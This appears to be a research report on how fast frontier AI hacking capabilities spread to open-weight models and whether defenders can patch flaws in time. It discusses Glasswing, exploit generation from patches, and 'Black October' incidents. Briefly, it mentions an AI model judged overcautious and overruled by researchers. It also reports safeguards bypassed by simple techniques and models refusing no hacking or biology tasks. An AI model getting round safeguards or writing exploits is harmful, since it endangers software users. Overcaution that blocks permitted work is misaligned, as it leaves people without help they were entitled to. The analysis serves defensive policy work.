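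The rates differ partly because the studies used different data. The RAND researchers counted a rediscovery only when somebody made the flaw public, so their rate understates the danger by leaving out any spy agency or criminal who found a flaw and said nothing. The flaws they studied had also been chosen by a specialist team to exploit and keep, and may have been unusually hard to find. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers often pay for reports of flaws, which attracts many people to the same code. Some of those people use the same automated tools and find the same easy flaws, which pushes the rate up.

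Small annual rates add up over several years. If others find a flaw with probability q each year, the chance that they have found it after t years is:

1 − (1 − q)^t

For q = 5.7% and five years, this is 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25%. The other rates give:

| Annual rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 25% | 44% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
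| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

A developer with many secrets will soon lose some of them, even at the low rate. If its model has found 1,000 flaws and nobody fixes them, others will find about 57 in the first year, more than one a week.

Some flaws are harder to find than others, which the formula ignores. At a constant 5.7% a year, a quarter of the flaws would become public in about five years. But Ablon and Bogart also followed flaws from the day of discovery, and estimated that a quarter became public within a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The two results probably differ because others find the easy flaws first, so a stock held for years is left mostly with hard ones. The yearly chance of becoming public is therefore higher than 5.7% for a newly found flaw, and lower for one that has survived several years.

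### Do AI systems find the same things?

All these rates are for human searchers, and AI can raise them by adding effort. If the amount of searching grew tenfold and the risk of rediscovery grew in proportion, RAND's 5.7% a year would become 44%, and the 15% from Herr and colleagues would become 80%. Others would then know half of the flaws after about 14 months at the increased RAND rate, or five months at the increased Herr rate.

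A secret flaw is also more likely to be rediscovered when developers' AI systems are similar. If a program has 1,000 flaws and two models each find a random 100, any flaw that one developer keeps secret has a 10% chance of being among the other's. If both models find the 100 easiest flaws, the chance is 100%. Frontier developers train their models on much of the same text and code with similar methods, so their findings probably overlap much more than random selections would.

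Several cases from 2026 support this, though they come from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that in July two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. The problem was to find an efficient way, without extra assumptions, to encrypt a message so that nobody can split it into two usable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, had failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. This time he had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work on it for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used the same model inside a system built to propose and criticise solutions. Both teams credited the model with the core ideas.

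The two teams did not start entirely independently, because Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at the same institute earlier that month. The case therefore shows only that different people can reach the same result when they give the same model the same question. But attackers often start with the same question too. Anyone who wants to break into many computers will use a model to search the most popular browsers and operating systems for flaws, and anyone interested in ciphers will try RSA.

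Models from different companies have also reached the same result. On 26 October, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Under this 27-year-old conjecture, certain logical puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. A Russian science report, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026), describes the two results as independent. It is hard to put down to chance that two developers solved such an old problem at about the same time, though the shared date may mean little because companies choose when to announce results.

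The unpublished encryption findings fit the same pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within months of each other, and Google was making progress in the same area. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disclosed whether their findings matched, so this is better evidence that they searched in the same places than that they found the same weaknesses.

A published result can also help people rediscover a secret one. CIRG noted that by the end of November, researchers had used OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to design slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. A developer that keeps one dangerous finding private may publish another result without realizing that it supplies a step others were missing.

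Some AI findings will stay secret longer. A discovery that took an unusual idea or an enormous amount of computation may remain private until others are willing to make the same effort, and similar models may all miss the same flaws. If only one developer has a model good enough to make the finding, rediscovery is fairly unlikely until a rival catches up. In hacking, a model comparable to Mythos Preview was public within about nine weeks of when Mythos Preview's internal use began. A developer with a finding from such a model should expect a few months of secrecy at most if the target is obvious, and should warn the people who can fix the problem right away.

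## How long is the window when it is measured?

In 2025 and 2026, open-weight models took two to ten months to match closed ones, depending on who measured and how. For hacking, the most recent estimates are about four to seven months. These figures measure the open-closed gap, which is the time between the first closed-weight model to reach a given level and the first open-weight model to reach it. This measure of the window best fits unsupervised misuse, and both dates are usually public.

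### How the clock works

Researchers choose a score, such as 50%, on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. They then measure the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, came out on 12 September 2024 and reached new marks on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 reached several of the same marks on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later.

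This lag can be measured only after open-weight models have caught up. On the day R1 came out, researchers could tell that open-weight models were at the level closed models had reached 4.3 months earlier. They could not yet tell how long open-weight models would take to match the best closed model of January 2025, which is the kind of estimate a defender wants after hearing of a dangerous new capability.

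For recent models, averaging only the gaps that have already closed underestimates how long open-weight models take to catch up. Suppose closed models passed ten new marks in June, and by October open-weight models have passed four of them. All four gaps are shorter than five months, since a longer one could not have ended yet. Their average is therefore also under five months, even if open-weight models take two years to pass the other six marks. Researchers can avoid this bias by assigning each gap to the date when an open-weight model closed it.

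The gap can also be calculated in more than one way. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20% on a test, and then a new one scores 40%. Closed models passed 25% ten months ago and 40% five months ago. Comparing the new model with the first closed model to reach its score gives a gap of five months. Another method measures the gap at every score that the new model is the first open one to pass, which gives several gaps between five and ten months, averaging perhaps seven or eight. The longer figure is closer to what matters for proliferation, because it reflects how long each level of capability stayed out of public reach.

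### General ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson updated the gap to four months and 8 points for the period since January (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

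In Epoch AI's table of scores, open-weight models rose from 146.5 points (DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025) to 151.6 (Kimi K2.6, April 2026), a gain of about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, they would need about seven months to gain 8 points, the size of the gap. Two models are too few for a reliable forecast, but the calculation shows that the backward-looking figure of four months can be too low as a guide to the future.

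Scores for single models are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150), released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 (158), released three days after Kimi K2.6. Taken alone, the interval would allow a lag of anywhere from zero to eight months. The uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller, because some errors raise or lower all the scores together.

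In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The window closes with the first open-weight model from any country, so a slow American developer does not lengthen it.

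Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer still on another Artificial Analysis index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on the model's release day that it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found much longer gaps. It set marks about 5 percentage points apart on each benchmark and counted each mark when an open-weight model first passed it, which gave about 110 gaps. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Both gaps had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

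That comparison needed many judgement calls, because few benchmarks test every important model. If the first closed model to reach a given score was never tested, the measured gap starts too late. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which gaps were sound enough to include, and the researchers overruled it several times when they thought it was too cautious. Many of the older scores came from the models' own developers. None of the 17 benchmarks was mainly about hacking.

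All these estimates are for the strongest open-weight models, which need data-centre hardware. Epoch AI has separately estimated that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware in under a year.

### Hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking alone. It used 70 short tasks and gave each model five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest suited an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

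AISI also ran the models ten times each on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

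AISI estimated from these results that the gap was four to seven months. Its earlier estimate, based on unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, was six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. DeepSeek V4-Pro stalled early on this range, so more attempts might not have helped. But when a model sometimes completes a task, cheap repeated attempts make up for much of its unreliability.

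Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results a week later. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the size of the gap depends heavily on the mark:

- **Average progress on The Last Ones.** Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before, had averaged 16, while the best American models now averaged 28.5.
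- **Completing the whole attack at least once.** Kimi K3 did this in one of ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do it. The most reliable closed models managed it in six or seven of ten.
- **Taking full control of a program.** On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Kimi K3 never got this far. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

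The same model was about three months behind on one mark and five months behind on another, and had not reached the third. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on that basis, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* linked the weakness to distillation, because Anthropic's filters block the exploit-writing answers needed to copy that ability.

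Open-weight models soon got better at exploits. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, at about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes one of these attacks, which let an attacker take files from the computer of anyone who merely visited a website. GLM-5.3 had an easier starting point than Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's search for unknown flaws, because it worked from patches that revealed where the flaws were but had not yet reached users. But it wrote the attacks itself, and in July Kimi K3 had failed to complete any attack of comparable severity.

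Epoch AI also has a version of its index for hacking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, which is between the score of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and those of GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. The leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

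### The December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 8 December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with better security than the older ones. It was the first open-weight model to do so.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each range. The first, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance and has antivirus on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never got past step 21. On the hardest range, Zero Energy, both models failed in all 12 attempts.

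There were too few attempts for these differences to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better hacker, and the tests could have missed a modest difference in either direction. The ranges also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI did not test exploit writing, which had been Kimi K3's weakest skill. Still, there is good evidence that the two models are close at attacking modestly protected networks.

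Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker would also pay for the failed runs. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 in total if three in ten runs succeeded, and about $420 if one in ten did. The model refused none of the tasks, so AISI's testers did not need to remove or evade any safeguards.

Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June to the day Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service. The weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Mythos 5, so the open-closed gap was nearly five months. With g = 4, the earlier efficiency formula gives that delay for a follower with a little over half the leader's effective computation. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, though the level of hacking skill that reached the public after that delay had changed.

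### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it compares | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2 months |
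| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Three new hacking ranges | November 2026 | 5 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag on different dates. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Epoch AI likewise counted back from October to get six to seven months for hacking, but GLM-5.3 was already out by 21 August, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) discussed it as a leading open model in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Mythos Preview, which scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on the hacking index, had come out four and a half months earlier. Measured at its release, GLM-5.3's lag was therefore probably under five months, close to AISI's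 figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by failing to filter them out, which raises its score above what it would achieve on fresh work. Open developers may do this more, or may tune their models harder for well-known tests, which could explain why the gap is shorter on public benchmarks than on private ones. If so, the private benchmarks measure the gap more accurately, and the gap in everyday work could be longer still.

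But the figure from private benchmarks may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its models reach given scores earlier. In hacking, AISI's December result had Kimi K3.1 Pro only about five months behind. Leaked questions can hardly explain that short gap, because the test ranges were new, so it is probably real.

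Gaps have tended to be longer on long attacks than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, a range that tests a long attack, as one would expect if small errors add up over many steps. AISI treats the longer gap as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The longer gap still deserves more weight in estimating when criminals will be able to automate whole attacks, because a model that can only do isolated tasks needs a skilled person to connect them.

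The tests may also make open-weight models look weaker than they are. In July, AISI did not spend time improving the prompts or tools it used with these models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with the weights can keep improving the prompts and tools for months, and can train the model further on hacking.

Old benchmarks, by contrast, can make a follower look closer than it is. Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing all models on a single set of tests, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. When the leading models approach the top score, a follower can match them on the test while remaining well behind in ability. This happened even between two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used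 to compare them. Newer and harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

The gap also changes when the leader makes an unusual jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. In November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better than Mythos Preview. If open-weight models had stayed five months behind the old trend, they would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until April 2027, so they had made a jump too.

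AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's jumps. They have since done so, but this is only one case. A leader that gets ahead through a method others find hard to copy could keep its lead for longer than the usual four to seven months.

### The hidden lead

All of these measurements start when people outside the company can use the closed model, or at least learn its scores. The developer may have had the model for months by then. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

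Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. A researcher who counts only publicly available models would leave it out, since it never had a general release. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI's table lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, so the choice between them changes any gap measured from o3 by almost four months.

An estimate of the whole window must add the leader's private period to the measured gap. If Anthropic had used Claude Fable 5.1 internally for 42 days before releasing it, as it did with Mythos Preview before the announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on Raschka's index would grow from 64 days to 106. The follower's private period doesn't need to be added. Moonshot must also have had Kimi K3.1 Pro for some time before publishing the weights, but the measured gap already includes that time.

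Comparing the companies' technical abilities requires accounting for the time each kept its model private. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking. If this was the version Anthropic's staff received on 24 February, Anthropic had the ability 58 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had its model internally before then, so the real gap between the companies was shorter, and nobody outside them knows by how much.

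The hidden lead could also mislead people about the trend. If leading developers began holding back their best models for six months, measurements of the gap would start six months later. Open-weight models would then appear to have caught up, even though the gap between the best existing model and the best downloadable one had not shrunk. Public data cannot rule out that this explains some of the narrowing since 2025.

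### Anthropic's forecasts

Anthropic has made two public forecasts of how soon others would catch up. In April, it forecast that a rival would take six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview in hacking, but that soon looked too long. In early May, after AISI tested GPT-5.5, Axios wrote that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

That forecast looks less wrong when other models are compared with the released version of Mythos Preview. Some of the early comparisons used a weaker internal version. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GPT-5.5 was still 3 points behind the released version, but by October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 6 points ahead of it. OpenAI therefore overtook Mythos Preview on this index within six months of its announcement, at or before the short end of Anthropic's range.

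In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which meant December 2026 at the earliest. By early December OpenAI and Moonshot clearly had models at this level in hacking. It is less clear whether Z.ai did. Lambert argued in October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures", but it scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Google probably had a model at this level too. Its Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, though general ability is only indirect evidence of hacking skill.

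So far the forecast looks roughly right, and if anything these models are spreading faster than it predicted. It runs until June 2027, and readers may disagree about whether two to four companies count as "many". The forecast was about how many companies would have such models, which matters less for misuse than whether any of them publishes the weights. Moonshot did so about five months after the prediction.

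According to Faisal, AISI now expects that open-weight models will likely match today's most capable closed models during 2027, including the OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy. If the recent gap of four to seven months holds, counting from AISI's 1 December report on those models, an open-weight model should solve Zero Energy between April and July.

### Biology

Public evidence on the gap in biology is limited. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one evaluation, in which the safety nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. A single comparison cannot show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities.

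The window is also harder to measure for biology than for hacking, because a written test does not measure success in laboratory work. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit there. To measure the gap, researchers would have to repeat such a trial with each new closed model until one showed a benefit, and then with each new open-weight model until one did too. These trials take months, so the window could easily close before the result arrived.

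If no model yet helps much in the laboratory, a short gap on written tests might therefore matter little for now. It would matter a great deal once a closed model does help there, because open-weight models would probably gain the same knowledge within months, as they have in hacking. Safeguards in open-weight models are unlikely to add much delay. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks SaferAI set it, including those with uses in both medicine and weapons.

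## Is the window long enough to prepare defences?

In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. In that time, a large software company can fix many of the serious flaws that a new model could exploit. The same period has been much too short for the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and in biology most countermeasures take years.

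### Five steps that use up the time

A software maker preparing for a model that can hack has to learn of the capability, get access to a suitable model, find the flaws in its code, fix them, and get users to install the fixes. For any single flaw, these steps happen in order, so the delays add up.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, gives a rough length for each step, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. The launch partners had access from the start, but the organisations that joined on 2 June began 56 days later, nearly half of a four-month window. After a month of searching, most of the early partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws (those rated high or critical), so 30 days is a fair allowance for a first search. According to Anthropic's May update, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch.

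It is harder to estimate when users will install a patch. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch arrives sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. Those 45 days give users time to update, so the table uses them as the installation time. The "slow patch" rows cover the case where the maker needs the full 90 days to write a patch.

| Defender | Access | Finding | Fixing | Installing | Total days |
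|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partner, average patch | 0 | 30 | 14 | 45 | 89 |
| Launch partner, slow patch | 0 | 30 | 90 | 45 | 165 |
| Admitted 2 June, average patch | 56 | 30 | 14 | 45 | 145 |
| Admitted 2 June, slow patch | 56 | 30 | 90 | 45 | 221 |

A four-month window lasts about 122 days and a seven-month one about 213. A launch partner with average patch times finishes patching well within either. An organisation admitted in June finishes within the seven-month window but about three weeks after the four-month one closes. If its patches take the full 90 days, it finishes after both have closed.

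The actual window was near the short end of that range. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, said on 29 September that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". This referred to GLM-5.3, which was out by 21 August, 136 days after the announcement. The model's safeguards gave defenders little extra time, because simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. On the schedule above, a launch partner would have had its first fixes in place by 21 August, and an organisation admitted in June about nine days after that.

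This schedule is optimistic because it covers only the first month's findings and assumes the maker can work on all of them at once. It also leaves out organisations that use software without making it. A hospital, for example, does not need access to the model, but it cannot install a patch before its supplier has written one, and it may have hundreds of suppliers.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

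Anthropic publishes separate figures for flaws that partners found in their own software and flaws that Anthropic found in open-source projects. Only the open-source figures include a running count of patches.

By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Some partners were also fixing flaws faster than before. One release from Palo Alto Networks, for example, contained over five times the usual number of patches.

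The partners' total has since grown a great deal. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that they verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scanning had added about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. The 129,000 includes minor flaws, so it isn't comparable to the 10,000 serious ones from May. It also comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

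By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security specialists had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and agreed that 1,094 of those were serious.

By then Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities, and it knew of patches for 97. "Disclosed" here means reported to the maintainers, not made public (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). About 530 of the disclosed flaws were serious, and maintainers had patched 75 of those.

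The latest count, from Anthropic (2026), is dated 2 November. The table compares it with the May count for flaws of all severities in open-source software:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
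| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled over these five months. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 that remained, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of these reports will turn out to be mistaken, however. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check.

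### Why maintainers had patched so few

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, so many patches were still to come. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count was probably too low. And the reports were adding to the work of already overworked maintainers, several of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

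The November figures suggest that the third reason matters most. By then, every flaw reported before 22 May was well past its 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates.

Companies that fix their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they have to check that a stranger's report is correct before they can start on a patch.

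Many of the reports take up maintainers' time for little benefit. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview. After hours of checking, his team was left with one low-severity flaw, according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026). Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many from all sources. This saves the team work, but anyone can now read about such a flaw before a patch exists.

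Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's small scanning effort verifies every finding and adds a reproducible demonstration before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in promoting this approach, and 15 projects are far fewer than 680. But Anthropic also says human checking is the step that limits its pace, and it has confirmed flaws it lacks the capacity to report.

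### Doubts about the figures

On 8 June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the search for flaws but found it strange that "almost none of them has been patched". He thought something about the data was fishy and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

Anthropic has answered part of this complaint. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines each count, and the company publishes a hash of each finding so that it can be checked later. It also lowered three totals in November after discovering that it had reported many flaws twice. Schneier's objection still applies to the 129,000 flaws in partners' software, which no outsider can check.

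The security company VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the November data, about a third of Anthropic's 629. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of progress.

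VulnCheck also mistook more than 1,600 entries marked as duplicates for flaws that other people had found and fixed first. By Anthropic's definition, these are flaws that Anthropic itself had listed twice, so they are not evidence of rediscovery.

VulnCheck is more persuasive on severity and usefulness. It reports that the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to decide on nine. It also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number of flaws used could also be low because defenders fixed them in time.

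### Attackers can learn from the fixes

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it is a risk to everyone else because an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and another eight from 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is not public.

By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also turn security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this against Firefox at a cost of $1,000 per attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that each attack took less than two days and that no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

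The $1,000 figure excludes much of what a real attacker would have to spend first. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preparations, and about as much on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

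The result still changes the timetable for defenders. The usual 45-day wait between releasing a patch and publishing the details is based on the assumption that attackers learn little from the patch itself. If an attacker needs only two days, even the weekly updates that Firefox and Chrome now ship may be too slow. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then to do so quickly.

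Each fix that defenders release through programmes like Glasswing during the window also gives attackers a hint about the flaw, which they can use when the window ends. Users who update promptly are safer, but those who never update may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

### Black October

Some security experts began calling October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws and attacks came to light that month. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #84* that AI played a significant role in many of them.

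The most prominent case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers used AI models to help find the flaws, which were about ten years old. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the patches. Either the details had leaked or somebody else had found the same flaws. Either way, defenders lost their head start before users could protect themselves.

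Attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied after the patches were released. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported on 22 October that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not yet seen one succeed. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency added the flaws to its list of those under active attack on 26 October and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. Attackers eventually broke into at least one system, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates that the feared mass break-ins had not happened.

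Federal agencies thus had about eight days from patch to deadline, much less than the 45 days in the timetable above. Versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, so their users have to upgrade, which can break websites that depend on the old version.

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but had not sped up defence. He and other experts think this imbalance could be temporary, because AI may eventually install patches automatically without interrupting a website.

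The month also tested a claim by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had, by his estimate, reached the same level, and that little had changed in the month or more since its release.

On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. But he still thought society would muddle through, partly because finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal must also get victims to visit a particular website.

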